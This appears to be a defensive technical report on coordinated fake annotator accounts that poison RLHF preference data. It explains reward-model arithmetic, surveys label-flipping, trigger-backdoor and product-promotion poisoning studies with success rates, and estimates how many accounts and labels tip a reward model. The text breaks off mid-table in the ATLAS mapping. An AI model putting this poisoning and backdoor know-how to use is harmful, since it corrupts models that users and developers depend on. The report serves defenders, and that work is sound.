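# Detecting coordinated fake annotators in RLHF preference data and quarantining their labels

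## How preference labels train a reward model, and what a Sybil attack is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows people a prompt with two answers, asks which is better, and gathers tens of thousands of these choices. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that agree with the choices, and uses those scores to train the language model further. Many of the people making the choices work through online platforms, where the developer may know them only by an account name. A party that secretly runs several accounts can slant the choices about a product or politician, for example, and the language model may pick up that slant. Protecting the data requires finding such accounts and quarantining their choices, which means keeping them out of training, without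 deleting them, until someone reviews them.

In this report, a comparison is one prompt with two answers, A and B. A label is the choice one account recorded on one comparison. An annotator is the person who chooses, and an account is the platform identity they use to submit labels. One person may hold several accounts. Preference poisoning means deliberately supplying false labels or comparisons to change what a model learns.

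### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used comparisons of many kinds of answer to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

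The procedure starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers.

1. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and annotators choose between them.
2. Developers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until its numbers predict the annotators' choices.
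3. The language model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in both OpenAI projects) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

No annotator takes part in step 3, so any error the reward model learned in step 2 passes to the language model unchecked. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the language model's answers drift from those of the fine-tuned model, which keeps the answers close to the kind of text that annotators labeled. This limits how far training can optimize for a faulty score but does not correct the score.

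Ouyang and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same to cover more comparisons. When only one account has labelled a comparison, its label can't be checked against another account's. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also asked each contractor to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so one person can add 36 closely related labels to the dataset in a single task. An account's share of the labels may therefore differ considerably from its share of the tasks.

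### How one label moves two scores

To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

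Training then minimizes, on average over all labels, the following loss:

loss = −log P(the answer the account chose is the preferred one)

The loss is small when the reward model already scored the chosen answer higher, and large when it scored the other answer higher. Suppose r(A) is 1.0 and r(B) is 0.5, so the model gives A a 0.62 probability of being chosen. If an account chooses A, the loss is 0.47. If the two scores were themselves the trainable parameters, one training step of size 1 would then raise r(A) by 0.38 and lower r(B) by 0.38, widening the margin from 0.5 to about 1.26. If the account chose B instead, the loss would be 0.97 and each score would move by 0.62 in the opposite direction. The margin would drop to about −0.74, and the model would rank B above A. Real training steps are far smaller, but a label that contradicts the current scores still moves them further than one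 that confirms them. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, a step on one comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers to other prompts.

With many labels on similar comparisons, the opposing pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share of labels for A. If 70% of the labels favour A, the margin settles near log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If 50% do, it settles near zero. Fitting a reward model therefore amounts to counting votes among comparisons that the model treats alike. The loss doesn't take into account who gave each label, so 1,000 labels from one person count as much as one label each from 1,000 people.

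*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the aim of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drift, without a separate reward model. For the language model that best meets this aim, the reward of each answer equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and developers can put the expression into the loss above and train the language model on the labels. Each label raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force where the model ranks the pair wrongly. A false label therefore affects the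 language model without first passing through a reward model that defenders could test. They can still use π and π_ref to compute the implied margin between the two answers' rewards, and inspect that instead.

### What a Sybil attack is

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave the name "Sybil attack" to "the forging of multiple identities". He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where a computer gives the same job, such as storing a file, to several partners in case some are bad. He distinguished an entity, which is the actual machine or person, from its identity, which is all that others can see. Using several partners works as a safeguard only if their identities belong to different entities. If one entity has several identities, a user who picks three partners may have picked the same entity three times.

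Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The obvious remedies have weaknesses that also apply to annotation. One remedy is to set every newcomer a task that uses up resources, but an entity with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. If newcomers do the task at different times, the entity can create any number of identities by reusing the same resources for each. A screening test for annotators has this weakness because one competent person can take it on Monday for one account and on Tuesday for another. Another remedy is to let accepted members vouch for new ones, but an attacker that controls enough members to vouch for a newcomer can admit as many more as it likes.

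He also calculated how much multiple identities weaken redundancy. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, a labelling project that can tolerate 5% bad accounts can tolerate only 1% bad people if each of them runs five accounts.

An attacker who can easily create accounts can defeat any rule that counts votes, because honest people have only one vote each. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, give majority voting as the typical case, in which an attacker can create enough Sybils to outnumber the honest voters. Their setting is machine learning spread over many computers, but the same arithmetic applies to labels. If three accounts label a comparison by majority vote, and honest annotators choose A with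 a probability of 0.7, three honest accounts return A 78% of the time. Replacing one of them with an account that always chooses B lowers this to 49%, and with two such accounts A never wins. Collecting more labels per comparison, the natural remedy for honest error, helps only if the extra labels come from different people.

Unlike the networks Douceur studied, an annotation platform has a central authority that can demand proof of identity, which helps the defender. His impossibility result therefore does not apply directly. The defence still depends largely on how firmly the platform ties each account to one person, because a verified account can later change hands.

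### Four sources of odd labels

Preference labels are harder to check than ordinary classification labels. If an account labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, anyone can look at the photograph and see the mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data typically has no true label, because different annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. They add that the finished model's behaviour is a late and noisy guide to any one annotator's work, since training mixes everyone's labels together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even a person who reads the data by hand cannot reliably pick out the poisoned labels, because each one could simply reflect an unusual taste. An unexpected label can have at least four origins.

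**Honest disagreement** is the most common cause of conflicting labels and the easiest to underestimate. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time in the summarization training data of Stiennon and colleagues, and the researchers who wrote the guidelines agreed among themselves only 73% of the time. The rate among annotators in the InstructGPT project was also about 73%. Stiennon and colleagues publish one comparison of two summaries of a post about a bride anxious over shopping for a dress. Summary A contains an inaccuracy, while summary B is accurate but misses the gist of the post. Four workers chose A and three chose B, and they could have split this way without anyone being careless. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets by cause and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified tasks and differences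 in response style, contrary to the usual assumption that disagreement is simple noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reports that even labellers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent disagreed when two answers were similar.

In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Unusually high agreement on hard comparisons may therefore be a sign that people have conferred, though conferring can be innocent.

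**Carelessness.** Tired or hurried annotators stop reading. Liu and colleagues assume that the label follows the real preference when the annotator pays attention, and is otherwise A or B with equal chance. If careful annotators choose A 70% of the time, an annotator who pays attention to only half the comparisons will choose A 60% of the time. Christiano and colleagues make a similar allowance in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Such errors shrink the expected majority for an answer but don't reverse it.

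Errors from real inattention are probably not purely random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets were skewed in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing careless accounts can therefore change what a model learns by as much as some attackers might hope to, so a defender needs a better reason to remove an account than that it looks unusual. Removal also may not help. Stiennon and colleagues excluded workers with lower agreement and saw no improvement in their reward model's accuracy.

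**Cheating for pay.** An annotator paid per task earns more by working faster, and may always pick the longer answer, let a script choose, or open several accounts to claim more work. (The summarization team removed the reward for speed by paying hourly regardless of output.) Several accounts controlled by one person are Sybil accounts even if that person doesn't care what the model learns. Their labels may well be similar, since one habit or script produces them all, but the similarity should appear across all subjects and isn't meant to promote any particular answer.

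In **coordinated manipulation**, the party behind the accounts wants a certain outcome on certain comparisons, called the target comparisons, and has an incentive to label the rest well. Wu and colleagues write that an attacker can sign up as an annotator, create fake accounts, compromise legitimate users' accounts, or pay existing annotators for the labels it wants. In the last case the accounts belong to real and separate people, so an identity check would not detect the attack. The attacker does not need to be able to write prompts or answers, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a malicious annotator who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic case. These labels are wrong together and in the same direction, so a fixed allowance for random mistakes does not account for them.

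### A running example

A small invented dataset illustrates these quantities. Each target comparison pairs a more even-handed answer, A, with one that flatters a certain product, B. The platform shuffles their order on the screen.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20,000, with one label each |
| Accounts | 100, with 200 labels each |
| Accounts that one party runs | 5 |
| Labels from those five accounts | 1,000 (5% of all labels) |
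| Target comparisons | 400 (2% of all comparisons), all about one product |
| Chance that an honest annotator chooses A on a target comparison | 0.7 |
| Chance that one of the five accounts chooses A on a target comparison | 0 |

The Sybil share, the fraction of labels that comes from Sybil accounts, is 5% over the whole dataset. On the target comparisons, it depends on how the platform assigns work. If the platform assigns comparisons at random, the five accounts can expect to label 20 of the 400, or four each. If annotators can pick their own tasks, the five could label all 400 and still have 600 labels left for ordinary work.

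Under random assignment, the false labels are hard to see. Honest annotators label the other 380 target comparisons and choose B on about 114 of them, so only 20 of roughly 134 labels for B, about one in seven, come from the attacker. Looking at single accounts helps little. An honest annotator who labels four target comparisons has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, probability of choosing B on all of them, so about 0.8 of the 95 honest accounts would be expected to have the same record as a Sybil account. The evidence becomes strong only when the defender pools the five Sybil accounts, because the probability that honest annotators would choose B on all twenty comparisons is about 3.5 in 100 billion. But the defender starts with 100 accounts and does not know which five to pool.

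## How much a coordinated minority can change a reward model

In the running example, one party runs five of the 100 accounts and always chooses B, the answer that favors its product. Fitting a reward model amounts to counting votes, so we can roughly estimate the damage with simple arithmetic. Experiments on real models show where the estimate holds.

### The share on the target comparisons

Let s be the Sybil share on the target comparisons. Honest accounts supply the other 1 − s of the labels and choose A 70% of the time, so the fraction of labels for A is 0.7(1 − s). The reward margin then settles near:

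margin = log( 0.7(1 − s) / (1 − 0.7(1 − s)) )

| Sybil share on the target comparisons | Sybil labels among the 400 | As a share of all 20,000 labels | Labels for A | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.1% | 66.5% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.2% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 80 | 0.4% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 28.6% | 114 | 0.57% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 160 | 0.8% | 42% | −0.32 |

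A Sybil share of 5% lowers the margin from 0.85 to 0.69, and A still scores clearly higher. Once the share passes 28.6%, the margin changes sign and the reward model ranks the flattering answer higher. That takes 115 labels, or about 0.6% of the dataset. A single account with 200 labels can supply all of them if annotators can pick their own tasks. If the platform assigns comparisons at random, the Sybil share on the target matches the overall share on average, so the party needs 29 of the 100 accounts. The effect of poisoning 1% of a dataset therefore depends heavily on the Sybil share on the target.

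The tipping point also depends on how often honest annotators agree. If they choose A with probability p, the margin changes sign at s = 1 − 1/(2p). This gives 44% for p = 0.9 but only 9% for p = 0.55, so close comparisons are by far the easiest to overturn. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the 73% agreement in the InstructGPT project would correspond to a p of about 0.84 and a tipping point of about 40% if all its comparisons were equally hard. Real datasets mix easy comparisons with near-ties, and the near-ties have a lower tipping point than the average agreement rate suggests.

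The sign of the margin matters much more than its size, because of what happens in reinforcement learning. With a drift penalty of strength β, the language model that best meets the training objective satisfies:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp(margin/β)

If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers with equal probability, a model trained on clean labels gives A about 4,800 times as often as B. With a 5% Sybil share, the ratio is still about 950, and no user would notice the difference. With a 40% share, B is 25 times as likely as A. These ratios are only indicative because real training stops well short of this optimum, but they show why a modest change in a reward model can have either almost no effect or a drastic one.

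Most researchers model the attack as flipping existing labels, which is slightly more powerful than labelling through Sybil accounts. In this example, flipping 80 of the 280 honest labels for A would produce a tie. An attacker using Sybil accounts would need 114 labels for the same result, about 1.4 times as many, because honest annotators would have chosen B on 30% of those comparisons anyway.

All of this assumes that the reward model treats the 400 target comparisons as one group, separate from the rest. In practice, the other 19,600 comparisons train the same parameters. If their labels generally favor even-handed responses, they will raise the margin again, and the false labels may also affect scores for other products. Experiments are needed to measure how strong these effects are.

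### Flipping labels that already exist

Wu and colleagues tested an attack with a very narrow goal, changing the score of one chosen answer. They trained a reward model based on the open model LLaMA-7B on a public dataset of about 30,000 question-and-answer items, with labels for which answer is less harmful. The attacker could flip labels but could not edit prompts or answers. In a promotion attack, the attacker tried to raise the score of the answer that a cleanly trained reward model scored lowest, so that it matched or exceeded the scores of other answers from the data. In a demotion attack, the attacker tried to lower the score of the highest-scoring answer. Both attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, and the reward model lost very little accuracy on test data.

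This is the most extreme result in their paper, and it comes from a single run because training was expensive. They attribute it largely to the structure of such datasets, in which the comparisons draw on a limited set of prompts and answers. Many answers are therefore identical or nearly so, and a few flips cover much of the evidence about the target. In the terms of the table above, the share was high on the target but tiny overall.

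The paper's other experiments, each run five times, required flipping more labels. On Amazon product reviews turned into comparisons, the attack succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and every time with 5%. Against a simpler linear reward model on the same data, it didn't succeed until 10% were flipped. In simulated robot tests with 10% flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time for one robot (Hopper) and only slightly more than half the time for the two others. In Atari games, the best attack succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% flipped. The attacker usually saw the whole dataset, but in the robot and Atari tests success fell only slowly as it saw less of the data. Existing filters for poisoned data made no significant difference in the language experiment.

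An attack meant to affect every answer requires more flipped labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model give longer answers without making it less safe. Longer answers would raise costs where providers charge by length. They again used LLaMA-7B, with a larger dataset of 330,000 items from the same source, and flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500. Their method, RankPoison, picks the labels to flip by their expected effect. As a baseline, they flipped the same number of labels at random among the comparisons in which the longer answer had lost.

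| | Clean labels | 5% flipped at random | 5% flipped by RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (words or pieces of words) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Answers that a separate model rates harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

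The attack changed the reward model modestly. The model had tended to score short answers higher, and after the attack it scored short and long answers about the same. The language model's answers still grew by more than a third, which fits the point about strong optimization of small score differences. A defender who checked only safety accuracy would have seen it fall by one percentage point.

Choosing the labels carefully strengthened the intended effect and limited the side effects at 5%, but at 1% RankPoison did no better than random flips. The method also worked for another goal. An attack that favoured exclamation marks raised the share of the model's answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case, since the attacker can inspect the entire dataset and flip any label in it.

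### Adding prompts or answers

Some annotation projects let annotators write the prompts as well as judge the answers. An attacker can then create target comparisons that no honest annotator votes on.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied this case with about 42,500 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, in which the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers. Their simulated attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that changes the model's behaviour, by labelling the more harmful answer as better wherever the trigger appeared. They then measured how often reward models based on LLaMA-2 scored the safer answer higher.

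| Conversations poisoned | 7B model, trigger present | 7B model, no trigger | 13B model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 42.5% | 74.5% | 45.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 74.4% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 74.1% | 28.4% |

With only 212 poisoned conversations, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, rising slightly for the 7B model and falling from 76.6% to 75.0% for the 13B model. So few conversations were enough because honest annotators never use the trigger, which makes the Sybil share on the target comparisons 100% from the first poisoned label. The attacker has nobody to outvote and needs only enough examples for the reward model to learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. This probably also explains why poisoning the most harmful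 conversations worked little better than poisoning random ones, whereas careful selection helped RankPoison considerably.

An attack can work without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to mention a certain name favourably or unfavourably. They used six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood. To simulate the attack, they took existing prompts and created new comparisons in which the desired kind of answer won. They added 3,500 of these to 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%), then trained reward models based on Google's FLAN-T5 XL.

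The attack barely changed accuracy on clean test data, which went from 72.6% to 72.7% on the Reddit data and stayed at 71.8% on the Anthropic data. But it increased how often the reward model preferred the attacker's answers over the ones people had originally preferred, from 64.7% to 89.8% on the Reddit data and from 22.2% to 87.8% on the Anthropic data. The 89.8% figure overstates the attack's effect, since the clean reward model already preferred most of the attacker's answers, which were written by a large language model and were fluent and close to the originals. The Anthropic result is stronger evidence. Even for negative mentions, the rate rose from 13.9% to 80.4%.

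The attack in Best-of-Venom is closest in aim to the running example, since it promotes a product without any hidden trigger. However, its attacker supplies the answers, which most annotators cannot do. An annotator who can only choose between A and B has to wait for a comparison in which one answer happens to favour the product.

### What survives reinforcement learning

A damaged reward model does not always produce a damaged language model. When Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to train language models with PPO, the backdoor appeared reliably only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the conversations, ten times the share that misled the reward model. This threshold was about the same for the 7B and 13B models. They tested the language models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model.

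One reason for the gap is that the attacker labels nothing in this stage. The language model has to learn the backdoor from prompts that contain the trigger, and at 0.5% poisoning only one prompt in 200 does. The required share fell to 3% when the researchers trained with PPO for two passes over the data instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It also fell to 3% when they poisoned only conversations about a single topic, murder, but the backdoor then worked well on that topic and not on others.

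Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Their result depends partly on two assumptions that help the attacker, namely that the developer does not check label quality and that it reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. It also depends on their use of conversations that other models had produced months or years earlier, which prevented the attacker from adapting its prompts to the model under attack.

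Later results do not support 5% as a general threshold. Wu and colleagues also tested their attack through RLHF, using a randomly chosen answer as the target. The model chose that answer less than 1% of the time without poisoning, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced PPO with best-of-N training, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt and then learns from the highest-scoring one. A single round at least doubled the frequency of the kind of answer the attacker wanted in most of their experiments, and further rounds generally increased it.

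Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reinforcement-learning stage, so it avoids the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr found. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three 7B models through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, whereas PPO required at least 4%. The DPO figure is roughly the share that corrupts a reward model. They examined attacks without a trigger separately.

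PoisonBench (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two types of attack in eight scenarios on more than 20 models, up from a handful in earlier work. The effect of an attack scaled log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, so there was no sign of a share below which poisoning is harmless. Larger models were not inherently more resistant. The backdoors also responded to triggers that were similar but not identical to those in the poisoned data. Work since 2023 has weakened the early impression that reinforcement learning protects a model against small amounts of poison. Reinforcement learning did protect models in one demanding case, under PPO, where the backdoor had to work on any prompt.

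The attacker may not need to be an annotator. Many chat services let users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a developer can train on these votes as preference labels. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user, using only prompts and these votes, could change what a model told everyone else after the next round of training. They inserted invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news. A service with millions of users has far less control over who votes than an annotation platform has over its annotators.

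### The case that attackers need much more

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the question mathematically. They asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset so that training produces a particular policy, meaning a complete rule for how likely the model is to give each answer to each prompt. For DPO, they proved a lower bound, a number of comparisons that no attack of this type can do without:

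n ≥ 2 × ⌈ (λ/2ξ) × (‖θ† − θ_μ‖ − √ε′)² ⌉ − n̄

Here n is the number of comparisons added and n̄ is the number already in the dataset. The parameters θ† are those of the policy the attacker wants, θ_μ are those of the starting model, and the double bars measure the distance between them. A penalty of strength λ keeps the parameters close to the starting model. The constant ξ is about 0.28, ε′ is the error the attacker will accept, and the half-brackets round up.

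The number of comparisons an attacker must add grows with the square of the distance the model is to be moved from its starting point, so a large move can take a very large attack. For example, with λ = 1, an existing dataset of 20,000 comparisons, a negligible error and a distance of 100, the attacker must add about 15,900 comparisons, which is 44% of the enlarged dataset.

The bound's last term subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so in this example the bound is negative, and rules out nothing, whenever the distance is less than about 75. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an attacker's policy usually differs enough from the starting model for the bound to be meaningful. That is plausible if the attacker wants to change the model's general behaviour. But an attacker who wants flattering answers about one product might change the policy on only a tiny fraction of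 prompts, and the distance could then be small.

The results for RLHF with a separate reward model are upper bounds on how many comparisons an attacker needs. They can't reassure a defender, because a proof that 10,000 comparisons are enough doesn't rule out an attack that needs only ten. An attacker needs none if the existing data already favour its policy.

Nika and colleagues also compare the two training methods and conclude that the further the attacker's target policy lies from the starting model, the harder DPO becomes to attack relative to RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO to be the easier target, but they studied a different kind of attack. In their experiments, the attacker wanted one type of behaviour after a trigger and was content with a measurable increase in harmful answers. The attacker in Nika and colleagues' proofs wants to fix the model's behaviour on every prompt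 within a small error. The proofs also assume that rewards and policies are linear or log-linear in features of the text, an assumption Nika and colleagues say they would like to relax.

They left attacks that only flip labels to future work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (November 2025) derived lower and upper bounds on the smallest number of flips such an attack needs to steer a model to a chosen policy. It also found that existing label-flipping attacks often use more flips than their effect requires. The number of flips could be reduced most when the reward model used few features relative to the size of the dataset. Earlier label-flipping experiments therefore show how many flips were sufficient, but an attacker may need fewer.

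### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each work lets the attacker do and how much it asks the attacker to achieve.

| Work | What the attacker can do | What it wants to change | Honest labels on the target | Poison used or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Flip any labels it selects | The score of one answer | Few | 0.3% in the extreme case |
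| Wang and colleagues | Flip any labels it selects | The length of all answers | Many | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Write prompts and label the answers | All answers after a trigger | None | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% after PPO |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add comparisons with its own answers | Mentions of one name | Few | 1% to 4.6% |
| Nika and colleagues | Add any comparisons, with full knowledge of the data and training method | The entire policy | All of them | Grows with distance from the starting model |

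The attacker in the proofs by Nika and colleagues is the most capable of the five, but it may need the most poisoned data because the breadth of its goal raises the requirement more than its knowledge lowers it. The attacks that need the least poisoned data target subjects that honest annotators have rarely or never labeled. A commercial or political manipulator will often have such a target, since a particular product or candidate may come up in very few comparisons.

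To flip the most useful 0.3% of labels, an attacker has to know which ones they are, but an annotator normally sees only their own tasks. Wu and colleagues found that some of their strongest attacks needed no information about the reward model and instead targeted comparisons with answers close to the chosen one. They point out that an individual annotator could follow such a rule. The attacker would still need to be assigned enough of those comparisons.

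### Label budgets and accounts

Most of the detailed results come from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained once on a fixed public dataset, which leaves large gaps for anyone applying them to a real annotation project. Commercial developers train much larger models and may collect new labels as the model changes. Collecting new labels could dilute old false ones or give an attacker repeated opportunities to add more. The comparisons across model sizes give no reason to expect that scale alone protects a model, but they don't measure the risk to a large commercial system.

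These studies also give the attacker a budget of labels, whereas a real attacker has to work through accounts. Wu and colleagues justify their budget by noting that fake accounts and bribes cost money and that an attacker can obtain only so many, but they don't model the accounts themselves. The researchers simulated their attackers by editing finished datasets, so no account had to pass an entrance test, keep up an acceptable record or avoid being linked to the others.

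In the running example, changing 0.3% of the dataset means changing 60 labels. To do that, Sybil accounts must label about 86 target comparisons, because honest annotators would have chosen B on about 26 of them anyway. If annotators pick their own tasks, one account can do this with fewer than half of its 200 labels. If the platform assigns work at random, each account would get only about four target comparisons on average, so the party needs 22 accounts. Those accounts would submit 4,400 labels, or 22% of the dataset, and could answer honestly on all but about 88 of them.

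## Recording the threat in MITRE ATLAS terms

An attacker posing as an ordinary annotator has to obtain accounts, get assigned the comparisons they want to mislabel, and get the false labels into training. A security team that suspects such an attack needs to describe it in terms that colleagues, the annotation platform and other developers will understand. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, publishes a catalogue of shared terms called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems).

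### What ATLAS contains

As of early October 2026, the latest release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) appears to be the one from July 2026. Four kinds of ATLAS entry are relevant to preference data.

| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack | Initial Access (AML.TA0004) |
| Technique | A way of achieving it, sometimes with narrower sub-techniques | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
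| Mitigation | A defensive measure, with links to the techniques it counters | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) |
| Case study | A real incident or a researchers' exercise, usually broken into steps with a technique for each | Tay Poisoning (AML.CS0009) |

Every identifier starts with "AML", which the rest of this section mostly leaves out. The catalogue grew from 15 tactics and 26 mitigations in the September 2025 release to 16 tactics and 37 mitigations in the July 2026 release.

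Techniques also have a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced to describe the level of evidence behind their use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. For example, Poison AI Model (T0018.000) is rated Demonstrated, and one of its case studies is an exercise in which researchers planted a false fact in an open model. Training Data Poisoning is rated Realized, and its case studies include real incidents.

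### T0020, the method

T0020, until recently named "Poison Training Data", is the closest match for preference poisoning. MITRE last modified the entry on 31 July 2026, and the new text fits this threat better than the old text did.

| | Older text | July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker manipulates | The underlying data or its labels | Data samples, labels or annotations, feedback, and the way data is collected |
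| How | By modifying them | By adding, removing or modifying samples, altering labels, or manipulating feedback and collection |
| What results | A hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later | Targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance, or a backdoor |

Sybil accounts submit new labels through the official channel without modifying anything, and the dataset accurately records their choices. Under the older text, an analyst had to stretch the word "modifying" to cover this, but the new text's reference to manipulated feedback describes it directly. The older text also focused on backdoors. An attacker who wants flattering answers about a product doesn't need a trigger, and the new text covers that case as biased behaviour.

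Both versions are still available. On 24 August 2026, D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, still listed MITRE's *Poison Training Data* under T0020. Someone who looks it up there could conclude that it does not cover manipulated feedback. An incident record should therefore give the ATLAS release as well as the identifier.

MITRE files T0020 under the tactic Persistence, which covers ways of keeping a foothold in a system, including leaving poisoned data behind. This suits preference labels well because closing a Sybil account does not remove the labels it has already submitted, and the next training run will use them again. According to the new text, the behaviour may also persist in a trained model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. Removing the labels from the dataset therefore protects future models but does not repair one already trained on them.

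### T0031, the effect

T0031, "Erode AI Model Integrity", belongs to the tactic Impact. It covers the effect on the victim, while T0020 covers the attacker's method. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes an attacker who degrades a model's performance with adversarial inputs, so that people lose confidence in the system over time. The victim then wastes time and money trying to fix the system and doing its work by hand.

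This fits a saboteur who wants the reward model to be useless, but it fits the running example poorly, because a party promoting a product needs users to keep trusting the model. General performance may not fall either, and it hardly changed in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments. A team that waits for degraded performance before recording an attack would miss this one. The phrase "adversarial inputs" is also awkward, since it usually refers to inputs to a finished model rather than the labels that train it.

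MITRE applies T0031 more loosely than the definition suggests, so a T0031 tag doesn't prove that anyone measured a decline in performance. In the PoisonGPT case study (CS0019), researchers edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on a test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but the case study cites T0031 because users may lose trust after reading false answers. The case study of a security lapse at the facial recognition company Clearview AI (CS0006) cites T0031 for damage that could have followed but did not.

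For preference data, it is more useful to apply a stricter rule, assigning T0031 only when a trained model performs measurably worse and stating on which prompts. Two other entries can cover the cases this rule excludes. Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) covers damage to the dataset itself, including the resources people waste on correcting it. User Harm (T0048.003) covers harm to individuals, which is closer to what happens when a model gives slanted buying advice.

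### The running example as a chain

ATLAS case studies describe an attack as a sequence of steps. The following steps describe the attack by the five accounts that always choose the flattering answer, B.

| Technique | Tactic | Maturity | What happens in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish Accounts (T0021) | Resource Development | Realized | One party opens five annotator accounts |
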